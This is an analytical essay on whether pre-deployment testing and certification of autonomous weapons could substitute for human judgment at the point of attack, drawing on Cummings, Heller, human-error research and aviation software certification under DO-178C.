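# Testing and Certification of Autonomous Weapons as a Substitute for Human Judgment at the Point of Attack

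## What it would mean for a certificate to replace a decision

On a modern airliner, a flight-control computer moves the rudder, elevators and ailerons many times a second. The pilots tell the computer what they want the aircraft to do, but nobody approves the individual movements. Regulators accept this because the manufacturer had to show that the software met a demanding standard before the aircraft could carry passengers. Once a soldier has switched on an autonomous weapon, it can also act on sensor readings without anyone's approval, picking out a target and attacking it. But many governments hold that a person should have some say in the attack.

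Some engineers, lawyers and officials argue that a person's approval of each attack would be unnecessary if trials showed that a weapon selects its targets as reliably as flight software moves a rudder.

The opposing view, that a person belongs somewhere in the decision process, has wide support, but there is much less agreement that someone must approve each attack. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. States have discussed these weapons for more than a dozen years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their expert group's working draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, contains a provision on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Turkey accepted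 the group's final report in September 2026 but, according to a United Nations transcript, recorded a reservation that the references to control and judgment should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control".

No treaty settles the matter. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for binding rules, counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating them. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the parties at a treaty review conference that November agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak wording to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. It remains unclear whether any future measures will be binding.

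### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. This definition closely follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. *Borrowing from Airworthiness*, a Canadian Forces College paper, quotes nearly the same definition from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a weapon that can "select and attack targets without human intervention".

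Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit, towards a stretch of desert. Its software searches for one model of air-defence radar truck, and when it finds a match, the drone dives into the truck. The crew chose the area and the kind of target, but nobody chose that particular truck.

Under the US definition, that last fact makes the radar-hunting drone autonomous. A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person selects an individual target or a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon engages nothing else. A general class, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad to count as a selection. The drone remains autonomous even if an operator watches a screen and can abort the dive. A Tomahawk cruise missile flying to a building that planners picked last week is semi-autonomous.

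Engineers often define autonomy differently. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that automated systems apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, while autonomous systems make decisions under uncertainty about an unstructured world. By that definition, the airliner's flight-control computer is automated, and the Patriot and Iron Dome missile defences mostly are too, although such systems can have the authority to launch by themselves. The military definition covers any software that selects targets, whether it applies a fixed rule or runs a trained neural network, so two weapons that meet it can pose very different problems for testers.

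There is also disagreement about how much of the machinery the word "weapon" covers. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that it should include the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs a whole force of drones, because the choice to strike increasingly happens there. If they are right, an authority that certifies only the drone has examined the wrong object, or at least only part of the right one. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a field in which no one can agree on what the term means. The functional definition is still the most useful for discussing testing, since it identifies the step in question, in which a machine rather than a person selects the specific target to attack.

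When that step goes wrong the result is a *wrong engagement*, an attack by the weapon on a person or object that it was not meant to attack. The drone dives into a water tanker. (The Pentagon's own term, "unintended engagement", is somewhat wider and takes in unacceptable collateral damage around a correct target.)

### The vocabulary of testing

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Suppose the drone's specification requires it to recognise the radar truck from two kilometres away in at least 95 passes out of 100. Engineers verify that requirement by flying the passes and counting the successes. Lawyers also use the word for an attacker's duty to check what a target is before striking it. The full term for that duty, *target verification*, avoids confusion between the two meanings.

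*Validation* means checking that a system that meets its requirements also does what its users need in the real setting. The drone might pass every test at two kilometres and still be of little use to the brigade that ordered it, because the enemy parks its radars under netting between houses and the specification doesn't mention netting. Verification would not reveal this problem, since the drone meets its specification.

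*Test and evaluation* covers trials of a system, during development and under realistic operating conditions, and the analysis of their results. For the drone, a test team might set out real radar trucks, dummies and civilian lorries on a range, switch on jammers, and work out why the software mistook one of the lorries for a radar. The same trial can serve both verification and validation, and official documents tend to group the terms together. For example, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the US national security agencies.

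*Certification* is a formal finding by an authority that a system meets a stated standard for a stated use. For example, an official might sign a document stating that a drone meets the army's standard for attacking a particular radar model in open desert. The finding covers only that use, so the army would need a new certification to send the same drone over a port city.

Military writers also use "certification" for people. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) makes certification one of four pillars for the use of lethal autonomous weapons, and uses the term for training and certifying the people who plan and launch the attacks. A well-certified crew can still launch a poorly tested drone, so the two meanings need to be kept separate. Below, "certificate" refers to one issued for the weapon.

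*Operating conditions* are the targets, terrain, weather, clutter and enemy behaviour for which a weapon has been tested and approved. For the drone, these might be one radar model, sand and scrub, clear daylight, sparse civilian traffic and the decoys known at the time of the trials. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performance without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". By these definitions, the drone could be extremely reliable over sand but lack the robustness to work in snow.

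### Judgment at the point of attack

*Situational judgment* is a person's assessment, from the facts of the moment, of whether an attack should go ahead. The *point of attack* is the time and place at which force is applied to a particular person or object. For example, an officer watching a drone's video sees a crowd of villagers towing a broken-down radar truck off the road, and she calls the drone away. Her judgment is situational even if she is a thousand miles from the truck, because it rests on what is true there at that moment.

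Governments use looser phrases. States in Geneva insist on a principle of "meaningful human control" to separate acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports. US policy instead uses "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has lacked a clear definition, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Either phrase could describe both the officer at her screen and a commander who studied a map in the morning, set the drone's search area and went on to other work.

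Deveraux defends the commander with the map, arguing that people always control an autonomous weapon because they design it, give it a mission and determine when and where to use it. He quotes Joseph Chapa, formerly the US Air Force's chief responsible AI ethics officer, as saying that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". This is a fair point about the slogan, and it explains how the Pentagon can say that an operator has always been in the loop while its own directive defines a class of weapons that need no further intervention after activation. The two are consistent if the loop includes switching the weapon on. The commander does exercise judgment in the morning, but it is not situational judgment, because by the time the drone finds a truck his facts are hours old and he has never seen that truck.

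Some older weapons also strike without such an assessment. When a cruise missile reaches a building, often nobody is watching to judge whether the strike should still go ahead, but a person did choose that building. Unless someone is watching the radar-hunting drone, its software chooses the particular target, and only the software can call off the attack at the last moment.

### Three claims about testing

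Arguments about tested weapons often slide between three claims that need very different support.

The mildest claim is that testing is necessary, meaning that no armed force should field an autonomous weapon without thorough trials. Hardly anyone disputes this. US policy already requires trials, and the defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would, by Liang's account, write testing criteria into law alongside a duty to ensure human judgment. People who want an operator to approve every shot can accept this claim, and so can people who want autonomous weapons banned.

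A second claim is that testing reduces how much supervision a weapon needs. Suppose trials show that the drone almost never mistakes a lorry for a radar truck. The operator can then stop checking the software's identifications and attend to what is around the truck. Perhaps one operator can watch five drones, or can veto attacks instead of approving each one. A person can still stop the attack. To support the claim, one would want to compare the same drone under close and lighter supervision and see whether wrong engagements increase when supervision is lighter.

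The *substitution claim* goes further, holding that enough assurance before fielding removes the need for situational judgment at the point of attack. Cummings comes close to it by proposing that the international community ask for "meaningful human certification" of such weapons instead of meaningful human control, but adds that the computer vision of 2019 fell far short of what a certificate would require. Because the claim is conditional, a person can accept it and still think that no weapon yet built qualifies for a certificate.

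The claim would still leave commanders to choose whether to launch, where, and against what class of target. Its supporters can also make it for some weapons and not for others. It is much easier to defend for a gun that shoots down missiles heading for a warship on the open sea than for a drone looking for fighters in a town.

These claims are easily confused. An official says that a weapon has gone through rigorous trials, which bears on whether the force met its duty to test, and listeners conclude that the weapon needs no supervision. Or someone observes that each round of testing has allowed a little less supervision and infers that enough rounds would remove the need for any. That may be true of some weapons, but it does not follow from the earlier reductions, because the trials may not have measured what the operator still contributes. The discussion from here on concerns the substitution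 claim.

### What the substitution claim needs

A drone's certificate can at best support a general statement, such as "within these operating conditions, the rate of wrong engagements is below a given figure". An officer at her screen has to decide whether the drone should hit a particular truck now. To replace her decision with the certificate, one has to assume that the present situation falls within the operating conditions, that the figure is low enough for what is at stake, and that nothing the standard left out would have changed her mind.

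1. *The requirement can be written down.* Engineers can verify a weapon only against a text. "Attack this model of radar truck" is easy to write. If the certificate is to stand in for the officer, the text must also cover her other reasons for calling off an attack, such as the villagers with the tow rope.

2. *The tests can show that the weapon meets the requirement.* The trials must be numerous and varied enough to establish the error rate that the standard demands, with the confidence that it demands. A drone that makes no mistakes in fifty flights has shown something, and the question is how much.

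3. *The battlefield resembles the tests.* Evidence from the range carries over only if the targets, terrain, weather, clutter and enemy behaviour that the drone meets are close enough to those in its trials. Failing that, something or someone has to notice the difference in time and stop the drone.

4. *The certificate stays valid in use.* Even if the drone and its surroundings match the certificate on the first day of a war, manufacturers update software, sensors wear, and opponents change their vehicles and learn what fools the drone. Either the original finding must survive these changes or the authority must renew it quickly enough to keep up.

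5. *Law and ethics accept assurance given in advance.* The law of armed conflict places duties on those who plan and decide upon attacks, target verification among them. Test results obtained months earlier would have to be an acceptable way of discharging those duties. It would also have to be morally acceptable to kill someone on the strength of a finding about a type of weapon, when nobody has considered the particular case.

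The claim requires all five conditions to hold at once, for the same weapon and the same use. The first four are largely matters of fact, and the answers will vary from one weapon to another and might change with better engineering. The fifth is a different kind of condition. It could fail even for a drone that never errs, if the law or morality requires a person's decision for its own sake, and it could hold for a class of drones that nobody ever manages to test well enough. A supporter who runs into trouble with any of the factual conditions can narrow the certified use (one radar model, open desert, daylight, no civilians within some distance) until the condition holds. The dispute is then about how much of war the narrowed use still covers, and who checks, on the day, that the drone is still within it.

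## The case for certifying the weapon instead of supervising the attack

Mary Cummings argued for certification in Technology and Society in 2019. Her argument starts from her doubt that the pilots and drone operators whom a certificate would replace have real control in the last moments before an attack.

Cummings first objects that "meaningful human control" is vague, since it could describe a person who launches a weapon from 4,000 miles away. If the phrase means that a person watches until impact and can abort, she thinks this arrangement often gives people a job they are likely to get wrong. She would rather ask, as control engineers do about any complex system, which tasks suit people and which suit the machine. She considers that question using two attacks in which people made the decisions and killed the wrong people.

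### Two mistaken attacks

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, the US Air Force hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The Air Force meant to hit a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the coordinates, and Cummings blames faulty maps and a review process that failed to catch the error.

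The other attack took place over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, when US F-15 fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone. Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters entered the zone carrying American, French, British and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel. The F-15 pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an airborne radar plane had cleared the Black Hawks to enter, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the fighters didn't know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

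Cummings sorts the two cases by how much uncertainty the people faced. The warehouse was a fixed target, and planners usually have days or weeks to prepare a strike on one. The helicopters were moving, unidentified and possibly hostile, so the pilots had little time. She cites research showing that people under such pressure tend not to weigh all the relevant information. Even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it, which is one reason armed forces let missile defences fire by themselves.

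The helicopter case is good evidence that having a person at the point of attack does not guarantee the right decision. The pilots judged the aircraft in front of them and were wrong. The case is weaker evidence that a machine would have done better. Someone on the radar plane knew the information that could have saved the helicopters, but it never reached the fighters. An autonomous weapon that depended on the same controller would have lacked it too.

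The embassy case is more awkward for Cummings's proposal. The fault lay in the coordinates, so certifying the bomb would not have prevented the attack. The error also arose during unhurried planning, the stage at which she wants humans in control. She accepts that people make mistakes then, but says that accountability is at least clear.

A similar failure seems to have occurred in 2026, when a US missile hit an elementary school in Iran and killed more than 165 people. The Republic reports that outdated intelligence likely led to the strike. Lawmakers then asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped identify the school as a target and whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams. The missile would have flown to the same place however well it had performed in trials.

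### Certifying the target and certifying the weapon

Cummings divides target identification into two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a particular building or person is a lawful target and sets the conditions for attacking it. At the design layer, the weapon must be certified through tests showing that it can identify and engage that target with better odds than a human.

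She thinks existing weapons already meet the standard for attacking fixed, well-mapped targets, and gives the Tomahawk cruise missile as an example. It can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike with an accuracy of metres. It navigates partly by matching what it senses against a digitised map of the scene. This form of computer vision uses no machine learning, and she considers it highly reliable. The missile doesn't tire, and nobody has to fly it past anti-aircraft missiles. A pilot on the same mission could in principle call off the attack after seeing civilians, but would have to notice them while flying and watching for enemy fire. The missile's drawbacks are its price, about $1 million each when she wrote, and the work needed to plan its missions.

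The Tomahawk missile has replaced aircrew who could take a last look at the target, and armed forces accept that loss. This is a precedent for doing without situational judgment. But the Tomahawk is only semi-autonomous, so its record provides little evidence about whether software should choose which truck in traffic to attack.

Cummings sets a higher standard for targets that move or emerge during a battle. The weapon should have to be proven significantly better than humans in similar circumstances at identifying the target, responding to unexpected events, and following the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when a force may fire.

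In 2019 she held that systems relying on machine-learning vision did not meet this standard and would not in the near future. The US military had worked on automatic target recognition for more than 20 years, but progress was slow and rates of false positives were high. Image classifiers failed on ordinary vehicles in unusual poses, and engineers did not know how to predict such failures. She therefore wanted people to keep identifying emerging targets and did not endorse fielding autonomous weapons against them.

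Machine vision has improved a great deal since 2019, so her verdict on the technology of that time doesn't show whether a current system would pass. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) raises the same worry about unfamiliar situations for newer AI-enabled weapons, arguing that the behaviour of trained systems outside their training conditions is "not reliably predictable".

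If a weapon did pass, Cummings argues, commanders would be obliged to use it, because sending an error-prone person when a better alternative was available would mean accepting avoidable deaths. She imagines a future weapon that detects a child in the last few seconds of its approach and diverts to a less harmful spot, which a human controller could not do with today's missiles.

This argument assumes that the number of attacks stays about the same. A weapon that halves the rate of wrong engagements saves nobody if its owner attacks twice as often. Cummings sees part of this problem when she warns that such weapons could weaken the inclination to seek diplomatic solutions, so she wants the strategic layer to get as much attention as the design layer.

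According to Cummings, the United States indemnifies weapons manufacturers against the cost of battlefield accidents. She would also make manufacturers answer for mistakes by ending that protection, especially for autonomous weapons. Manufacturers and the armed services that buy from them would have to certify that a weapon was safe and well protected against hacking, using international standards that did not yet exist.

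Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, likewise places responsibility for an AI system's actions on its developers, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reports. A company that had to pay for wrong engagements would also have reason to keep the certified use narrow and to report faults early. Liability would not have helped in the Belgrade case, though, because the manufacturer could have replied that its bomb worked.

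### Heller's defence of deciding in advance

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller gave the proposal its most detailed defence in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of the decision and has steady hands.

Heller considers a Human Rights Watch scenario in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. Human Rights Watch thinks that a soldier would understand the scene, but that an autonomous weapon might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller replies that telling a toy from a rifle is object recognition, which suits machines. If the mother shouts something like "put your toys down", software can recognise those words too, perhaps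 in more languages than the soldier can.

But Heller concedes that in the hardest version of the example, where the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing clear, a human is better able than an autonomous weapon to recognise that the children are playing and that she fears a terrible misunderstanding. He then supposes that the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has recently seen a friend die and is in the middle of a firefight, and that the boys are fifteen. Heller argues that being able to judge correctly is different from doing so, and he expects this soldier to make a serious mistake.

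Human failings can also affect how a weapon is programmed and activated, but Heller expects fewer errors at those stages than during combat. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive "Type 1" thinking from slow, deliberate "Type 2" thinking. Soldiers in combat, and operators supervising a weapon during combat, mostly have to rely on Type 1 thinking. The people who program and activate the weapon can take their time, consult others and look at its past performance. Heller therefore concludes that certification is a better safeguard than control.

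The chance to reason calmly is a strong argument for deciding in advance, but people who decide early lack current information. An engineer who spends a month deciding how a drone should recognise a radar truck may reason very well, but she cannot know that villagers will be towing one off the road on the day of the attack. Deciding early is often better when the relevant facts change slowly, as with a bridge. In a town where people are moving about, current information may matter more than calm reasoning.

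### How often people misidentify targets

Heller's case rests on a large body of psychological research, most of it from laboratories and training ranges. In one series of experiments, Joshua Correll and colleagues briefly showed police officers images of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects such as phones and wallets, and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot. The officers mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men. They could tell guns from harmless objects equally well whatever the man's race, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. Kevin Fleming and colleagues found that American military cadets more often mistook tools for weapons after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

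Fatigue and fear further impair human judgment. Heller describes an experiment in which 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target in error. He gives a figure of 33 per cent for a later study in which the tiring task also required them to hold back responses. When Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made police officers anxious and had them face suspects who either held a gun or were surrendering, the share of wrong responses almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent. In a Norwegian study of severely sleep-deprived cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to fire at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.

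These studies mostly concern snap decisions at close range, and some used police officers instead of soldiers, so they are less informative about an operator at a desk who has several minutes and a video feed. In an older naval experiment that comes closer to that situation, Bruce Perrin and colleagues gave trained air-defence officers six 18-minute scenarios in which they had to judge the threat from approaching aircraft, using radar emissions, flight schedules, radio replies and changes in speed and height. The order in which evidence arrived strongly affected the officers' conclusions, and they gave more weight to evidence that supported the conclusion they reached. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

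Estimates from actual wars also suggest that better identification could save many lives. Heller cites Gregory McNeal's figure that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and Larry Lewis's figure that it caused 50 per cent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

None of these experiments tested a weapon's software on the scenarios given to people, so there is no machine error rate to compare with the human one. Heller mentions a commercial threat-detection product that recognises certain types of weapon with nearly 95 per cent certainty. Recognising a rifle is only part of the task, because many people who carry one in a war zone are not lawful targets. The human error rates are high enough to make Cummings's standard worth pursuing, but they are not evidence that any weapon has met it.

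### How well people catch a machine's errors

Unlike a soldier with a rifle, an operator who supervises an autonomous weapon has to notice when the software is wrong to propose or begin an attack. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and to overlook or stop looking for evidence against it.

Heller reviews research suggesting that over-reliance on automation is hard to cure. In a 2010 survey of the field, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that it affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that warning people to check the machine's decisions does not prevent it. It typically appears when several tasks compete for people's attention. A reliable machine can make it worse, because people who trust a system more are less likely to detect its failures. An operator whose drone has been right 999 times in a row will probably not check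 its next decision carefully.

People can also trust a machine too little. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, its combat system had correctly shown the plane climbing, but crew members believed it was descending. Patriot missile crews in 2003 are the usual example of trusting a machine too much. Heller adds that an operator can watch constantly and become exhausted, or relax and then have to switch to intense concentration within moments, when errors are especially likely.

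Most of this research predates the targeting software now in use, which adds the problem of volume. According to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*, which quotes the news site 404 Media, the US Army told the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, that AI had helped it identify 55 targets a day during a recent deployment. The Army said more advanced tools might raise the number to 5,000. That increase would cut the time a single reviewer working around the clock could spend on each target from about 26 minutes to about 17 seconds.

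On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for a hearing that day, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment, along with former Air Force ethics officer Joseph Chapa. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in safety audits, makes a similar point about intelligence work. She says in the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that there is little reason to think people double-checking an AI system's output will catch every mistake.

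Some of the sharpest critics of military AI agree with Heller that a person's approval can be an empty formality. Heller would therefore put the effort into certification instead of supervising the attack, but Khlaaf takes the weakness of human checking as a reason not to rush inaccurate systems into military use.

### Improving the operator's position

Human error is a reason to remove the operator only if operators can't be helped to make fewer mistakes. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a critic of autonomous weapons, has proposed spending money instead on studying where soldiers' reasoning fails and then on better training, monitoring and accountability. Heller replies that training has a poor record. Reviews for the US and Canadian militaries found that teaching people about their biases, or asking them to consider the opposite of what they believe, has little effect that would last under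 the pressure of combat.

His own survey contains a better answer than training. He reports that one promising way to limit the influence of emotion is to change the setting in which people choose, as when a cafeteria puts the healthy food first. He dismisses this for soldiers because armies can't choose the setting of a firefight, but they do choose much of the setting in which a remote operator works. They decide how many drones one person watches, how long a shift lasts, in what order evidence appears on the screen, and whether the operator has to form an opinion before seeing the software's answer.

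The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who favour restrictions, says human control should require full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a quick means of calling off the attack. Heller treats that list as proof that control demands more than any person can do. Engineers could equally treat it as a specification for the operator's workplace and test whether it is met.

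A large army could have a person review each of the 5,000 daily targets if it wanted to. At ten minutes per target, the work would take about 833 hours a day, or roughly 104 people working eight-hour shifts. But more reviewers would not by themselves eliminate automation bias, and some attacks cannot wait ten minutes. The argument for letting the machine fire is strongest when a crew has only seconds to stop an incoming rocket, because extra reviewers would not help.

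Giving a human the final decision over lethal force achieves little if that person has 17 seconds to make it. This objection applies to two proposals for human control. Americans for Responsible Innovation has publicised a letter, signed by its president and others, that urges Congress to keep the final decision with humans. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, similarly recommends that AI support the most critical targeting tasks without replacing the people who do them.

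The operator's powers also matter. Suppose that a drone's software chooses the wrong target in 2 per cent of its attacks, and that an operator who can only stop attacks catches 30 per cent of those errors. The rate of wrong engagements falls to 1.4 per cent. Even if automation bias keeps the operator from catching any errors, the rate stays at 2 per cent, because a veto cannot raise it. The crew of the Vincennes could fire on their own initiative, which is why their distrust of the machine was deadly.

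An operator with a veto will sometimes stop a lawful attack, and the delay may let an enemy escape or fire first, which can also get people killed. The more serious objection from the certification side is that a commander who believes someone is checking may send the drone into a crowded area where he would never have sent it alone. The 2 per cent figure, measured in the desert, would not apply there. This is a good argument against pretending that an overloaded operator is a safeguard, but it leaves open whether a well-placed one would be. Answering that requires comparing the weapon alone with the same weapon under a competent person able to stop it, which Cummings's standard does not do.

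### Better on average, worse in some cases

A weapon that makes fewer mistakes than people overall may still make more of them in the situations that matter most. The invented numbers below show how this can happen over 1,000 encounters between a drone and a possible target. Of these, 900 are ordinary and 100 are unusual, like the one with the broken-down radar truck surrounded by villagers.

| | Wrong in 900 ordinary encounters | Wrong in 100 unusual encounters | Wrong in all 1,000 |
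|---|---|---|---|
| Human crew | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Autonomous weapon | 9 (1%) | 20 (20%) | 29 (2.9%) |

The weapon cuts total mistaken attacks by more than 40 per cent, and an authority that looked only at the last column would certify it. Yet people in unusual situations are four times as likely to come under mistaken attack as they were with the crew. If unusual encounters rise from 10 per cent of the total to more than about 21 per cent, the same weapon becomes worse than the crew overall.

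Real crews probably do worse in unusual situations too, and Heller's exhausted recruit illustrates how much worse they can do. That would narrow the gap or even reverse it, but nobody can tell from the average alone. Errors also spread differently. Every drone of the same type runs the same software, so a flaw that makes it mistake one kind of farm vehicle for a radar truck will recur across the fleet until someone finds it. Human crews vary more, although the experiments on race and shooting show that people can share a bias too.

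Supporters of certification can best respond by tightening the standard. Cummings already requires the weapon to handle unexpected events better than people do, as well as to identify targets accurately. An authority could also require it to beat a rested, well-equipped crew separately in each kind of situation, with extra weight on errors that kill civilians. This would address the problem shown in the table above, though it would take many more trials. But someone would have to list the kinds of situation before testing began, and an operator at the screen can call off an attack for a reason not on the list.

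## How flight-control software earns its certificate

Aircraft certification also begins with a list, in this case of possible failures. Before a new airliner enters service, the manufacturer's engineers consider each function its systems perform and ask what would happen if it stopped or acted at the wrong moment. The worse the possible outcome, the more evidence the regulator expects for the software involved.

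### From a possible failure to a software level

If the flight-control computers drove the nose hard down just after take-off, everyone on board would probably die, so engineers class that failure as catastrophic. Bad advice from the software that suggests an economical cruising height would burn some extra fuel, so that failure counts as minor. Under DO-178C, the standard that developers of airborne software follow, each class of failure corresponds to a software level, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety (Mobility Engineering, *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, 2017). The table gives the standard's requirements as counted in *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools.

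| Level | Worst result of a failure | Conventional limit per flight hour | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | may exceed 1 in 100,000 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | none | 0 |

Aviation rules require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". According to the training company Sassofia (2024), this means that nobody expects the failure to happen to any aircraft of that type during their operational lives. If an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, together they fly 60 million hours. A failure with a rate of one in a billion per hour then has about a 6 per cent chance of happening to any of them.

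The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the one-in-a-billion target to the accident record. Airliners were having about four accidents per million flying hours, and aircraft systems could be blamed for roughly a tenth of these, or four per 10 million hours. The objective became less than one such accident per 10 million hours. A large aircraft might have 100 different failures that could each kill people, so dividing the total among them leaves a limit of one per billion flying hours for each. An authority that wanted a comparable limit for wrong engagements would need a good record of how often armed forces now attack the wrong people, but the available estimates are rough.

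Engineers can often calculate whether a hardware design meets the limit. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) extends this rule even to structural parts of a system.

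Software doesn't wear out, so engineers have no comparable failure rate to put into the calculation. A programming mistake can sit harmlessly in every aircraft of a type until a particular combination of inputs triggers it, and it produces the same wrong result whenever that combination recurs. No test programme could run for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so regulators instead ask for evidence about how the developers wrote and checked the program.

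### What the developers have to show

The US standards body RTCA published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the equivalent text as ED-12C. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts the standard as a means of complying with its rules, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D* tells applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

An objective is something the developers must be able to demonstrate. They start with what the aircraft needs, write requirements for the software, refine those into more detailed ones, and write the code from these. Reviewers check each step against the one before. Testers write their tests from the requirements, so that a programmer's misunderstanding doesn't end up in both the code and the test. Developers must also be able to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement.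 This helps them find requirements that someone may have forgotten to implement and code that may do something nobody asked for.

Some objectives also require independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* defines as verification by someone who did not produce the item. Rapita Systems counts 33 such objectives among the 71 at level A, although other published counts give 30.

### How engineers know that they have tested enough

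Hundreds of tests can run without ever executing the faulty part of a program, so testers measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. Level A software must meet a demanding measure called *modified condition/decision coverage*.

Ground spoilers are panels on the wing that rise after touchdown to press the aircraft onto its wheels. Suppose the requirement is that they rise if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C) are on the ground. In code, this is "A and (B or C)". Each condition can be true or false, so there are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

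| Test | A: armed | B: left wheels down | C: right wheels down | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot armed the spoilers, and their results differ, so this condition affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the right wheels. The measure requires such a pair for every condition.

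A weaker measure would require only that the whole decision come out true once and false once. Tests 1 and 2 would satisfy it, but they would also pass a program whose author had forgotten the right wheels, a mistake that test 4 catches. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with 20 conditions has more than a million combinations, but 21 well-chosen tests can be enough.

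The work is still laborious. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, is NASA's step-by-step guide for the people who check level A software.

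Coverage can't show that a requirement is wrong. When a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in September 1993, its software kept the spoilers down, as its requirements specified, until both main landing-gear legs carried weight or the wheels were spinning fast. In a crosswind on a wet runway, the left leg touched down about nine seconds after the right. The spoilers rose too late, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

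### Why coverage says little about a neural network

In ordinary software, branches in the code determine what the program does, and testers can find and count them. A neural network's output depends instead on numerical weights set by training on examples.

A very small network could multiply an object's length in metres by 0.8 and its height by 0.6, add the results, and label anything above 8 a truck. A truck 8 metres long and 4 metres high scores 8.8, and a car 4 metres long and 1.5 metres high scores 4.1, so both labels are right. Suppose training goes badly and the height weight comes out as 6 instead of 0.6. A tester tries the truck, which scores 30.4, and a bicycle 1.8 metres long and 1 metre high, which scores 7.44. Both labels are still right, and the two tests have covered both outcomes of the program's only decision, so coverage is complete. But the car now scores 12.2, and the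 network labels it a truck.

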